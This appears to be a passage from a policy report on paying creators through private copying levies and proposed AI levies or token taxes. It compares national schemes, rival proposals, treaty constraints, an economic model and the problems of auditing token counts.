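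Few members read these reports. SCAM, a society for documentary makers and journalists, has 57,094 members and counted 165 downloads of its report for 2023. Eighteen of the 24 societies could not give reliable download figures. It is sensible for someone who gets €20 a year not to read the accounts, so publishing them helps mainly if someone with more time, such as a public supervisor, reads them on the members' behalf.

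### Spain pays from the budget

If private societies are hard to supervise, a government could pay the compensation itself. Spain tried this after repealing its levy at the end of 2011. The culture ministry set the amount each year, and the money came from the state budget.

Spain's levy collected about €100 million in 2009, but the state budget gave the societies only about €5 million a year from 2012 to 2016, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Return to the Levy*. The harm from private copying is unlikely to have fallen by 95% in so short a time. Part of the earlier revenue was hard to justify because the levy also charged businesses, but that can't explain most of the drop.

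In *Padawan*, the Court of Justice had faulted the old levy as indiscriminate. The law lecturer Pedro Letai also objected, in *It never rains, but it pours* (2012), that the new arrangement was more indiscriminate than ever, because every taxpayer now contributed, including people who owned no copying equipment.

Spanish societies, among them the audiovisual producers' society EGEDA, challenged the scheme, and the Court of Justice agreed with them in *EGEDA* (2016). It held that a state may in principle pay compensation from its budget, provided that the people who make private copies ultimately bear the cost. The private copying exception does not cover companies, but Spain paid from general revenue, which included taxes on companies, and had no way to exempt them or refund their share. The Spanish Supreme Court then annulled the scheme.

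The result is slightly odd economically, because a levy on phones also charges people who never copy anything, and about €5 million a year came to only about 11 cents per inhabitant. The Court's distinction makes more sense as a rule about who owes a debt, since a person who buys a phone can at least make private copies with it.

Spain restored the levy in July 2017, with exemptions and refunds for professional buyers. The provisional rates were low, at €1.10 for a smartphone compared with about €8 in France. Wolters Kluwer expected revenue to be far above €5 million but well below €100 million.

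### Finland halves the payment

Finland switched to a budget payment in 2015 for better reasons. Levy revenue was falling even though people still made copies, and the government found it harder and harder to decide which devices to charge for. The new payment was €11 million a year. Kretschmer's figure of €1.60 per inhabitant implies that the levy raised about €8.5 million in 2009, so rightsholders at first received more under the new system.

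The Finnish parliament also added safeguards, described in *New system for compensating private copying* (Alén-Savikko, 2015). Under the law, the amount should correspond to fair compensation. An impartial institution had to study how much people copied, with advice from a board that included interested groups, and from 2017 the government had to take the findings into account. Parliament told ministers to prepare for additional levies on devices in case the budget did not provide enough.

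In 2024 the Finnish government decided to halve its private copying payment to €5.5 million a year from 2025. Kopiosto, a society that distributes part of the money, estimates that this comes to about 2.5 cents per copy, which implies about 220 million copies a year. When someone copies a film, 10 to 15 people typically share the 2.5 cents, so each gets about a fifth of a cent.

Kopiosto expected individual payments to fall from 2026. Its film fund AVEK, which had supported about 3,100 films and other works since 1987, had to make drastic cuts in 2025. CISAC and four European and international associations protested in a statement published by EVA, the association of visual artists' societies. They said the government had not properly assessed the effect on rightsholders.

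The associations also cited *EGEDA*. The Finnish scheme looks vulnerable under that ruling because Finnish companies pay taxes too. But the associations acknowledged that the ruling had caused none of the expected problems before the cut. Rightsholders had little reason to challenge a scheme that paid more than the levy it replaced. Finland is now the only EU country that pays compensation from its budget, as Estonia has also returned to a levy.

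### Earmarking and private custody

Earmarking legally restricts the money from a charge to a named purpose, but it doesn't guarantee how much money there will be. Finland kept paying rightsholders for private copying, as its law required, but paid them half as much. The duty to carry out research did not prevent the cut, because the final decision was still made in the yearly budget.

A levy that goes directly to a collecting society is safer from this kind of cut, since a finance minister cannot use the money to close a budget gap. Societies can still lose revenue in other ways. German levy revenue fell by 88% in 2011, far more than Finland's, when manufacturers disputed the new tariffs. But the German societies still had a legal claim they could negotiate over or take to court, whereas the Finnish societies could do little except protest.

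The state keeps some control even when private societies hold the money, because a parliament can repeal the levy, as Spain's did, or change what the societies may spend it on. In March 2020 the French government allowed societies to use the quarter of the levy reserved for cultural spending to make emergency payments to authors and performers who had lost work in the pandemic. In December it extended the permission and let the societies keep the recipients' names secret. The payments quickly reached people who needed them, but the secrecy suspended the main rule that let outsiders see where the cultural money went.

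In normal years, private custody reduces accountability somewhat. The French parliament decided that a quarter of the levy should support culture, but it does not vote each year on whether €75 million is the right amount, or whether a festival deserves the money more than a school. The societies' committees and general assemblies decide how to spend it. Songwriters can at least vote in their society, but workers who lost their jobs to AI would have no such body unless the law created one.

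French inspectors had trouble finding out how much the levy matters to the people who receive it. Alaoui and colleagues considered matching the societies' payments with tax or social security records, which would have shown whether the money went mainly to struggling artists or to people with other good incomes. They dropped the plan because processing the data would have taken too long and the societies were reluctant to hand over names, even with privacy safeguards. The inspectors recommended that societies regularly give the supervisors anonymous figures on individual payments, but those figures cannot show who depends on the levy without data on other income.

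## Proposals to charge AI companies and pay creators

Before AI, law professors proposed levies for online file sharing, which spread copies much further than tape recorders did. Neil Netanel's 2003 plan would have allowed free non-commercial file sharing and charged companies whose products gained value from it, such as internet providers and computer makers, a levy of about 4% of their prices. William Fisher suggested a similar scheme in his 2004 book *Promises to Keep*. A government office would tax devices and internet access, estimate how often people played each registered work, and pay its owner accordingly.

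France came closest to adopting the idea. In December 2005 the National Assembly voted 30 to 28 for a "global licence", which would have let internet users share files legally for a monthly fee. Music and film companies protested, and the Assembly reversed the vote in March 2006.

A fair rate would have been hard to set. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, lists research that found piracy did not reduce sales, or even increased them, and other research that found it reduced sales by between 3.5% and 64%. But supporters of the levy were right that enforcement would not stop file sharing. Sales rose when France and Sweden announced anti-piracy laws, but the effect usually vanished within six months.

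Licensed services then solved much of the problem. iTunes sold single songs cheaply, Spotify offered a large catalogue for a subscription, and unlicensed music listening has fallen since 2010. If free sharing had been legal, these services might have attracted fewer customers. This is a good reason not to set a statutory price for AI training too early.

The comparison with Spotify is limited because Spotify could get most popular music from a few large record companies, while AI developers train on billions of pages and images, mostly by people who have never licensed anything. YouTube's automatic system, Content ID, handles copying on a similar scale. By 2021 it had processed hundreds of millions of claims, and in more than 90% of them the copyright owner chose to earn money from the video instead of blocking it. But Content ID matches videos to originals, and most AI answers contain no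 recognisable copy to match.

### Six designs

A company would owe a training levy for using works to train a model, and an output levy for supplying AI services or their output, regardless of what data it had used for training.

In the EU, either levy would have to fit with an existing opt-out. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access to them. Owners can opt out by reserving their rights, for example in a file that web crawlers can read, and a company then needs their permission.

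In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), Martin Senftleben proposed an output levy to pay for social and cultural funds for authors. In *Consent and Compensation* (2024), the legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun preferred a levy on the use of unlicensed works, combined with a right to opt out. Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, wants a flat-rate levy to pay creators, according to heise online's *Legal scholars*.

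Politicians and companies have also proposed charges. In July 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed an interim fee in a draft report. The digital policy organisation Open Future examined his proposal in *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025). On 20 March 2026 Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, called for a levy in the *Financial Times* article *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*. On 10 November Open Future published a more detailed mechanism of its own in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026).

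| Proposal | Trigger | Base and rate | Recipients | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senftleben | Supplying AI that can replace human works | Share of AI revenue, rate open | Social and cultural funds for authors | No payment at the training stage |
| Pasquale and Sun | Using works without a licence | Several options, with 5% of revenue as an example | Owners of the works used | A regulated price for works whose owners have not opted out |
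| Drexl | Providing or operating AI services | Flat rate, amount open | Creators, including those whose works nobody used for training | No disputes about proof and no long negotiations |
| Voss's draft | Not clearly defined | 5–7% of global revenue, as an interim measure | Rightsholders | Not clearly defined |
| Mistral | Offering AI models commercially in Europe | 1–1.5% of revenue | A European fund for new content and culture | Protection from liability for training on openly accessible material |
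| Open Future | Commercially supplying access to models in the EU | Share of EU revenue from model access, rate open | Creators, other rightsholders, libraries, archives and similar bodies | Freedom to train on public content despite opt-outs |

Which revenue is counted matters as much as the percentage charged. Suppose an AI company earns €10 billion worldwide, including €1 billion in the EU. Voss's interim fee, charged on worldwide revenue, would be €500 million to €700 million. Mistral's levy would be €10 million to €15 million if it applied to European revenue, so the company would pay at least 33 times as much under Voss's draft. Open Future pointed out that the draft also did not specify whose revenue counted or from which activities. The fee for a company like Google would depend heavily on whether advertising next to AI answers was included.

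Reports differ on the levy rate Mistral proposed. Its head of external affairs told AFP that the company was suggesting 1% to 1.5%. *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture* (Torregano, 2026) gave 3% to 5%, and Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) cited a report of 1% to 5% that Mistral had not confirmed. The AFP figure is the most reliable because it comes from a named official.

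Mistral's proposal offers developers the most for their money. They would pay a small, predictable charge and no longer face lawsuits over training on material from the open web. Mistral itself would benefit from this protection. In early 2026 the French news site Mediapart accused it of using copyrighted books, including *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. Mistral told AFP that it respected opt-outs but that popular works were hard to exclude because people had posted so many copies online.

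Open Future would also replace the opt-out for public content, but would give creators a stronger claim. If a newspaper had free news stories and a paywalled archive, AI companies could train on the free stories without its permission, and the newspaper and its writers would receive money through collecting societies. The newspaper could still refuse access to the archive or license it separately. The proposal covers only training, so it would not authorise a chatbot to fetch today's news story to answer a question.

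This gives the newspaper a reason to put more stories behind the paywall if it expects to earn more from a licence than from its share of the levy. That would work against Open Future's aim of supporting freely available information. Open Future would reserve a fixed part of the fund for libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects, which might offset some of the damage.

Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt, but a company that sold access to an open model would have to pay. Open Future leaves some difficult details unresolved, such as where exactly to draw the line for open models and how to charge when nobody sells model access as a separate product. It consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs while developing the proposal but takes sole responsibility for the content.

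Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences for sharing works freely, told the European Commission that it favoured a levy-funded "general open information ecosystem fund" without a right to remuneration (Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026)). Under this plan, no author could demand payment for a particular use. Open Future would give rightsholders a legal claim to payment, which they could not sign away and would exercise through collecting societies. The Finnish budget cut is one reason creators might prefer the legal claim.

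Pasquale and Sun would let owners remove their works from training data, but only after documenting that the AI system had produced infringing output. Owners who stayed in would share the levy, and AI companies would pay less if they had already licensed many of the works they used. Pasquale and Sun suggest charging for datasets, training runs, answers or subscriptions, or taking a share of spending or revenue. They also suggest comparing spending on data with spending on staff and computing. If all three contributed equally to a model, data owners should receive as much as the company spends on either staff or computing. However, nothing about how models work makes equal contributions likely.

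Pasquale and Sun expect critics to object that payments would be tiny. They calculate that a levy of $5 million would pay at least $25 per book for Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that developers used for training. A levy of $50 million would pay $250 per book. These sums look reasonable because the collection is small. The same $50 million would pay owners one cent per image for the five billion images in LAION-5B, a dataset for training image generators.

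### Paying for copying or paying for competition

Suppose a developer trains a model on a novel that nobody buys any more. The novelist loses nothing, but a translator whose work is not in the training data loses half her customers to the model. A payment for copying would go to the novelist, and the translator would receive money only if the payment were for competition.

Drexl argues that AI displaces human works without copying them, so creators deserve support whether or not a developer used their works. This avoids having to find out what is in the training data, but it raises the question of why only creators should benefit, since AI may take work from call-centre staff too. Drexl replies that democracy depends on journalists and artists, and that AI models will get worse without new human works to learn from. Those would be reasons to subsidise culture even if no creator had lost any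 income.

The private copying precedent supports paying for copying, because the levy compensates for copies of recordings. It was never meant to compensate café bands that lost work to the gramophone. *Padawan* ties the charge to copying, and under *Reprobel* publishers have no claim of their own. A freelancer who only faces a new competitor has an even weaker claim than publishers do under these rules.

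The German government's bill for the 1965 copyright act included a charge on the use of works whose copyright had expired, for the benefit of living authors. Parliament introduced the tape recorder levy but rejected this charge. The legal scholar Adolf Dietz revived the idea in 1990 and proposed that living authors should hold such a right as a community. An output levy could rest on a similar right, because it too would charge for material that no individual author owns.

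The precedent supports output levies better on the question of when to collect them. Manufacturers pay the private copying levy when they sell a phone, although it compensates for copies the buyer may make later. Similarly, an AI company could pay when it sells access to a model, to compensate for copies it made during training. Open Future's mechanism would work this way and would apply wherever the company trained the model, so the company could not avoid the charge by moving training to another continent.

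The harm from training is much harder to fit into the private copying rules. Suppose a model is trained on ten million books and then takes a tenth of the market for light fiction. Leaving out any one book would barely have changed the model, so copying that book did its author almost no harm. But if the developer had left out all the books, there would be no such model and no lost sales. This problem has never arisen under the private copying test, because a home copy of an album replaces at most one sale of that album. A law on AI payments would need to specify whether to measure the harm work by work or for all authors together.

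### Treaty limits

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets countries make exceptions to authors' right to control copying if the exceptions pass a three-step test. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The last two conditions also appear in the EU rules on private copying.

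Home copying is fairly easy to defend under this test because the exception covers only individuals, and rightsholders could not have licensed every household. A statutory licence for AI training would be much broader. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* accepts that such a licence would have a narrow purpose and a limited group of beneficiaries, but warns that it would cover almost any work a developer could put in a dataset. A licence that broad might not count as a special case.

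A compulsory licence also raises a problem of normal exploitation where a market already exists. OpenAI has licensed content from the *Financial Times*, the Associated Press, Axel Springer, Le Monde and Prisa Media, and a compulsory licence would take away such publishers' power to refuse. Most bloggers have no comparable market. A licence would therefore be safer if it excluded works whose owners actually offer licences, which Open Future's exclusion of paywalled content partly does. Paying authors reduces the prejudice to them, but it does not make a very broad exception a special case.

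An output levy avoids the test if it leaves authors' rights as they are. But the less it has to do with copying, the more it looks like a tax. EU tax measures generally need the agreement of every member state, whereas copyright directives can pass by a qualified majority. An EU levy on AI revenue would therefore be much easier to adopt if lawyers could present it as payment for the use of copyrighted works.

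Treating an AI levy as payment for the use of works would limit how governments could spend the money. The Berne Convention requires countries to treat foreign authors like their own, and the Court of Justice has banned discrimination in funds financed by private copying levies. Mistral wants a European fund to invest in Europe's cultural sectors, but creators elsewhere whose works were used from the web would have an equally good claim to the money.

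### An economic case for a statutory licence

Peukert compared four policies: a free exception for AI training, an exception with an opt-out, a market in which developers need owners' permission, and a statutory licence. Under the licence, developers could use all works and would pay a share of revenue set by an independent authority. Peukert found that the licence did at least as well as the other policies for society as a whole under most assumptions.

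The model starts from how much users value AI:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers may use. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how much missing data reduces the value of AI. If owners withdraw 10% of all works, the value of AI falls by 10% when γ is 1 and by 19% when γ is 2. The factor μ measures how fresh the data is. It equals 1 if people create enough new works to replace those that go out of date, and is below 1 otherwise. The exponent m determines how much freshness matters.

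Peukert wants payments to encourage new works, because paying for existing ones creates nothing new. A free copyright exception gives developers all existing works but pays for no new ones. An exception with an opt-out, which resembles current EU law, does worst in Peukert's model because it also pays for no new works and lets owners withdraw existing ones. The model makes the opt-out look worse than it is, because in practice owners may opt out so that they can sell a licence.

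The evidence that AI reduces the supply of new works comes mainly from stock photo sites. One study found that contributors uploaded 21% less to a site that had used their material for training. Another found a decline of roughly 20% after Unsplash released images for commercial AI use. A third found that the number of images made without AI fell by about 20% after a site began to accept AI images, but it measured the effect of competition, which payment for training might not reverse. Peukert notes that none of the studies could establish why people contributed less. Photographers who give pictures away on Unsplash may care more about recognition than money.

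The benefits of a licence have to be weighed against higher prices. In the model, a royalty that takes a share r of AI revenue changes the price to

p = A(1 − κ) / (1 − κr)

where κ (kappa) lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when AI companies compete more strongly. As an illustration, let κ be 0.5 and users' maximum valuation A be €100. A 5% royalty raises the price from €50 to about €51.28, and people buy 2.6% less. To leave users no worse off, the royalty must make AI about 2.6% more valuable.

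Whether users gain from the royalty depends heavily on m. Suppose the supply of new works has fallen 20% below what is needed, and the royalty restores it completely. If m is 0.5, AI becomes 11.8% more valuable and users clearly gain. If m is 0.1, AI becomes only 2.3% more valuable and users lose slightly. Peukert lists the importance of new data, which m represents, among the questions on which evidence is limited.

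Peukert calibrated the full model with estimates of the value of AI, the decline in new works, the cost of creating them, and the costs of opting in, opting out and administering a licence. In an online version, readers can change the assumptions about pass-through, overheads and fresh data and see how the ranking changes. Peukert thinks a different demand curve or level of competition would change the size of the effects more than the basic trade-off. The ranking might change if royalties greatly slowed AI innovation, and a royalty close to zero or a free exception could then be better.

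Peukert also concludes that users would bear most of the cost, but their share of a charge on revenue could be well below Peukert's estimate. If supplying another answer cost an AI company nothing, the royalty would give it no reason to raise prices. It would keep 95% of its revenue at any price, so the price that earned it the most before the royalty would still earn it the most afterwards. Running a model does cost money, so companies would probably pass some of the royalty on to users.

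Directing money to new works would also be difficult. Collecting societies usually pay according to past use or sales, so much of the money would go to the owners of existing hits. Payments as small as those most SACEM members receive are unlikely to lead to many new songs. Peukert considers collecting societies second best to automated administration.

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta helped to pay for, Bartłomiej Biga (2026) treats access to training data as a straightforward trade-off in which easier access for developers means less income for owners. He considers the EU opt-out a reasonable compromise, though he thinks an unrestricted exception could add more to GDP. Peukert, by contrast, thinks that users, creators and AI companies can all gain if payment keeps new works coming. Their disagreement depends largely on how strongly creators respond to payment, which the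 stock photo studies did not test.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, objects to compulsory payment in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), arguing that nobody can identify all the owners of works in a training dataset and pay them in proportion to what each work contributed. That is probably true, but private copying levies do not do this either. CFC, for example, divides money among French newspapers using page views and an old survey. The objection is strong against a scheme that promises exact payment, but much weaker if the scheme openly accepts rough estimates.

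### Why many rightsholders want to keep the right to refuse

Under a statutory licence, authors are entitled to payment but cannot refuse the use of their work. A novelist who does not want a machine to imitate her style would have to accept a payment instead. German authors lost a similar power to refuse home taping in 1965, but they had already offered to license it for a fee, whereas many authors today object to AI training itself.

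The French music industry split over Mistral's levy. Torregano reported that SACEM welcomed it cautiously, while producers called for voluntary licences. These positions fit the two groups' interests, because a producer with a large catalogue can negotiate directly with an AI company and most individual songwriters cannot.

Rightsholders also worry that the rate would be too low. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. At Mistral's top rate of 1.5%, a company would need $100 billion in revenue to owe that much. The comparison is imperfect because the settlement concerned books taken from pirate libraries and covered past conduct, while a levy would be due every year. Still, authors could reasonably object to such a low price for a licence to use almost everything.

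A low statutory rate could also damage voluntary licensing, because a developer has little reason to pay a publisher €10 million for material it can use anyway. Mensch says the levy would complement direct deals, which would continue for uses beyond training (ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*). Open Future would also keep licensing for paywalled content, but a paywall does not help a novelist whose book other people have posted online. *ACI Adam* excluded pirated copies from the private copying levy, and a licence for everything accessible on the web would need an equally clear rule on them.

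On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament largely sided with rightsholders, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, according to the summary on its legislative website (*Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*). The adopted text, also titled *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), opposes giving AI companies a global licence for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Ten days later, Mensch proposed an arrangement very similar to the one Parliament had opposed.

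Members of the Parliament asked the Commission to promote voluntary collective licences for each sector, respect owners' refusals and look for a way to pay for past uses. If a company failed to disclose its training data properly, they wanted courts to presume that it had used protected works unless it proved otherwise. Voss's draft would not have let the company rebut that presumption.

In its resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making AI companies compensate news publishers if their services demonstrably took away readers and revenue. This comes closer to payment for competition, since publishers could be compensated even where an AI answer copied none of their text. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which has the sole right to propose most EU laws.

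In *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing*, Open Future doubts that voluntary licensing can do what the Parliament expects, and objects that the resolution sets the goal of a working market without explaining how to get there. Pasquale and Sun point to Australia's bargaining code for large online platforms and news publishers, an earlier attempt to strengthen one side in such a market. The Australian competition authority counted more than 30 agreements that it thought highly unlikely without the code. Such a code could also work for newspapers and AI companies, but it would do little for a freelance illustrator with nobody to negotiate for her.

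### When the fee stops at the publisher

Even a successful licensing market may not pay the people who wrote the works. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a paper from the university's Institute for Information Law that makes this point about licences under Article 4, whose fees go to rightsholders, often publishers or record labels. The paper examines AI levies and residual rights in light of a UN covenant. Residual rights are claims to payment that an author keeps after transferring copyright.

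A freelance journalist may sign a contract that gives a newspaper all rights to an article. If an AI company later buys a licence from the newspaper, the freelancer receives only what the contract or the law requires. German law gives authors a separate payment when a publisher starts a new type of use that was unknown when the contract was signed. EU law lets authors ask for more if their original fee turns out to be disproportionately low compared with later revenue, but one article's share of an AI licence may be too small to meet that condition. Freelancers may also fear that asking will lose them future work.

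Private copying levies offer a tested way to ensure that creators are paid. French law gives authors and performers fixed shares of the levy, whatever their contracts say. Open Future's proposal borrows this idea by guaranteeing them a share of its fund, but it doesn't specify how large. Publishers will probably fight over that share, as they did after *Reprobel*.

Senftleben's social and cultural funds would bypass publishers. They could support a writer whose income has collapsed, which an equal payment of a few euros to each writer cannot do, but they might give nothing to most of the writers whose works the developer used. Mistral's fund would be even further from individual compensation, because it would invest in new content. ITPro notes that most creators consider payment for their own work crucial.

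### What the Commission is considering

The European Commission opened a consultation on copyright on 29 September 2026, with a deadline of 3 November. It asked about AI, piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a separate part on AI licensing and enforcement. The phrase "potential initiative" suggests that the Commission had not yet committed itself to a new law.

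The European Commission wants creators to earn more and AI companies to get easier access to protected works. A levy combined with a statutory licence is one way to do both. But the Commission's reply to the Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), does not mention a levy. The Commission said it would explore measures to help copyright owners and AI companies agree on licences. It was also completing a study on a register of opt-outs and preparing a review of the 2019 directive.

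The Court of Justice had not yet ruled on Article 4 in Case C-250/25 when the Commission wrote that reply. The judgment could change what each side is willing to accept. If Article 4 does not cover AI training, developers will need permission for nearly everything they use, and a levy in return for a licence will look cheap. If it does cover training, they can already use for free any work whose owner has not opted out, so they will have much less reason to pay a levy.

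## How AI use could be measured and charged

Most proposals for paying creators would take a percentage of AI companies' revenue, but a law could also charge for tokens, computing power or chips. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes versions of all four. The four differ in who has to file, how companies could avoid them and what they discourage.

| Base | Who files | What the law counts | Ways to avoid the charge | What it discourages |
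|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | AI company or its cloud provider | Number or price of tokens | Changing the token, running an open model privately | Long answers and long reasoning |
| Revenue | AI company | Sales of AI services | Hiding AI in a bundle, using it in-house | Low-margin sales |
| Computing power | Data centre operator | Server hours, calculations or receipts | Using one's own data centre, moving abroad | Training and other heavy computing |
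| Chips | Manufacturer or importer | Number or price of chips | Renting servers abroad, keeping old chips | Replacing old chips with better ones |

A charge on chips would most resemble a private copying levy. A few companies would pay once for each chip, and nobody would need to know what the buyer did with it. A charge on tokens would depend on how much the AI was actually used, which GEMA could never measure for home taping.

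### Why tokens are not a standard unit

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed list, and the model writes its answer in pieces from the same list. The list for OpenAI's older GPT-4 has 100,277 entries. Common English words often have their own entry, but the tokenizer may split a Hindi word into several fragments.

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) counted tokens in matching Hindi and English sentences. The Hindi sentences needed 4.78 times as many tokens as the English ones with GPT-4's tokenizer, but only 1.79 times as many with Mistral-Nemo's.

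Because of these differences, a fixed charge per token would vary by language and tokenizer. The American investor Mark Cuban has proposed a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. If the charge were 50 cents, a text that takes a million tokens in English would be charged 50 cents, while its Hindi translation would be charged about $2.39 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 90 cents with Mistral-Nemo's.

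A law could set a lower rate for Hindi, but how to compare languages is not obvious. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found that Bangla took fewer tokens than English per byte of text but twice as many per character. The two measures differ because computers use more bytes to store a Bangla character than an English one.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and these tokens count as output. In the same tests, Grok-4-Fast used an average of 295 tokens on each Bangla item to produce 2.6 emojis. The seven other systems used between 1.4 and 4.4 tokens per emoji.

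An AI company could also reduce a fixed charge per token by changing its tokenizer. If each new token held twice as much text, the company could double its price per token, earn the same revenue and pay half as much in charges. Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced a token tax bill in the US House in August 2026. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar explained that the bill taxes the higher of two measures so that companies cannot avoid the tax by redefining the token.

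*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of the value of tokens and 3% of AI revenue. At these rates, the charge on tokens raises more than the charge on revenue only if the tokens are worth over 1.5 times the revenue. This could happen if a company gave away much of its AI, but the tax office would then have to value tokens that nobody had paid for.

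### A token tax, step by step

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is a position paper that describes how a government might collect a tax on AI output. It calls for research on the idea and lists several unsolved problems.

One proposal would add a surcharge to inference at the point of sale. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, wherever the servers are. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills customers in Greece $1 million for tokens in a month would owe Greece $100,000. AI companies with revenue below a threshold would pay nothing.

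The cloud provider, which rents servers to the AI company, would act as an intermediary between the company and the government. Large cloud providers already record how much computing their clients use and whether it is for training or inference. The law would also require them to record token counts, compare these with the AI company's figures and report the tax due. This works best if the two companies are independent. Google, for example, runs its own models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on a combined company, but it would then be checking its own figures.

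The cloud provider would begin with a black-box audit, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs. This can work well for visible text if the tokenizer is public. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) compared token counts for Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick on Ukrainian news text, and the service's count was within 1.8% of a local one. But Claude and Gemini have no public tokenizer, and an outsider cannot count hidden reasoning. A company could also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it names.

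If the black-box audit fails, the provider applies a norm-based rate, an idea Irwin and colleagues take from countries such as Norway. This rate is based on the average token use for each type of model. Suppose the average is 1,000 tokens per answer and a million tokens cost $10. A company that gives a million answers and reports 400 tokens for each would owe $400 at a 10% rate. Under the norm, it would owe $1,000.

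Languages would need separate norms. A tax office could base them on a text that has the same meaning in every language, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which *Inherited Weights* (2026) used to compare tokenizers in 31 languages. A meaningful average is harder to find for AI agents, which may finish one task in seconds and work on another for hours. A norm would also overcharge a company whose answers really were short.

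The last resort is a white-box audit, in which the AI company must show auditors how its system generates tokens. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), an auditor with access to the model needed only about 70 queries to reliably catch a provider that misreported its token counts. Companies are likely to resist such audits to protect their trade secrets. But Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that black-box audits and norm-based rates are still unsolved, so for now their whole system depends on the white-box audit.

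Much of this auditing seems unnecessary for the proposed tax. The tax is a percentage of the amount billed, so it can be calculated from sellers' invoices, which tax offices already know how to compare with customers' accounts. Token counts matter mainly if the tax is a fixed sum per token or if the use isn't billed.

The percentage rate also weakens one of their arguments for taxing tokens instead of computing power. They imagine a company that learns to write the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the calculations. A tax on calculations would fall by half, even though the code could replace just as much human work. They expect the token tax to stay the same. A fixed charge per token would, but a tax of 10% of the price would fall if the company passed its savings on to customers.

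### Fixed charges and falling prices

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a unit of AI work costs $1 and carries a fixed charge of 10 cents. If prices fell as fast as costs, the same unit would cost 7.7 cents a year later, and the charge would rise from 10% to 130% of the price. After two years, the charge would be about 17 times the price.

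Private copying levies had the same problem as storage became cheaper. Hungary's levy on a 32-gigabyte music player was about a seventh of what it would have been if the one-gigabyte rate had applied to every gigabyte. If AI prices fell 13-fold a year, a fixed charge on AI use would need to be cut to a seventh after about nine months to keep pace, but the French commission that sets private copying tariffs went ten years without updating its method of valuing copies.

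A law could reduce the charge automatically each year, but no single rate of reduction would suit every use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

These figures measure the cost of a given level of performance. The average price of a token may fall more slowly, because many customers switch to newer, more expensive models. A fixed charge per token would raise the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. Cuban's 50 cents would add 2% to the price of a model that costs $25 per million tokens, and 200% to one that costs 25 cents. Some customers would then use a large model for work that a small one could do.

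Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If the unit is a token, a charge of even a hundredth of a cent would come to $100 per million tokens, 200 times Cuban's upper limit.

A percentage charge avoids this problem because it would never exceed the price. At 10%, it would fall from 10 cents to less than one cent as the price of the unit fell. The government would then collect as much as before only if people bought 13 times as much AI.

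### Which revenue comes from AI

A percentage charge requires a rule for which revenue comes from AI. This is fairly easy for a company that sells little else. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A 3% charge on all of it would come to $510 million for the quarter, if customers still bought as much. A single country would probably charge only the revenue from customers there.

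Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, so a charge of $510 million would have nearly doubled the loss if the company had been unable to pass any of it on to customers. Taxes on gross receipts allow no deduction for business costs, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. A government can therefore collect them from AI companies that pay no corporate income tax because they make no profit. But such taxes take a large share of the earnings of companies with low margins. A reseller that buys AI for $95 and sells it for $100 would lose $3 of its $5 margin to a 3% charge.

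AI revenue is harder to identify when a company sells AI as part of another product. If office software costs $25 a month without an AI assistant and $30 with one, the assistant seems to account for $5. But the company could stop selling the cheaper version, which would leave no price to compare. The tax office would then have to split the $30 based on cost, use or some formula, and the company would have good reason to argue for a small AI share.

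American sales taxes already raise similar problems, because companies sell access to AI as tokens, credits or flat subscriptions. TaxProf Blog's *AI Tokens and Sales Tax* excerpts an article in which three tax lawyers advise focusing on what the customer receives rather than on the label. Even then, one state may treat the service as software and another as data processing or information.

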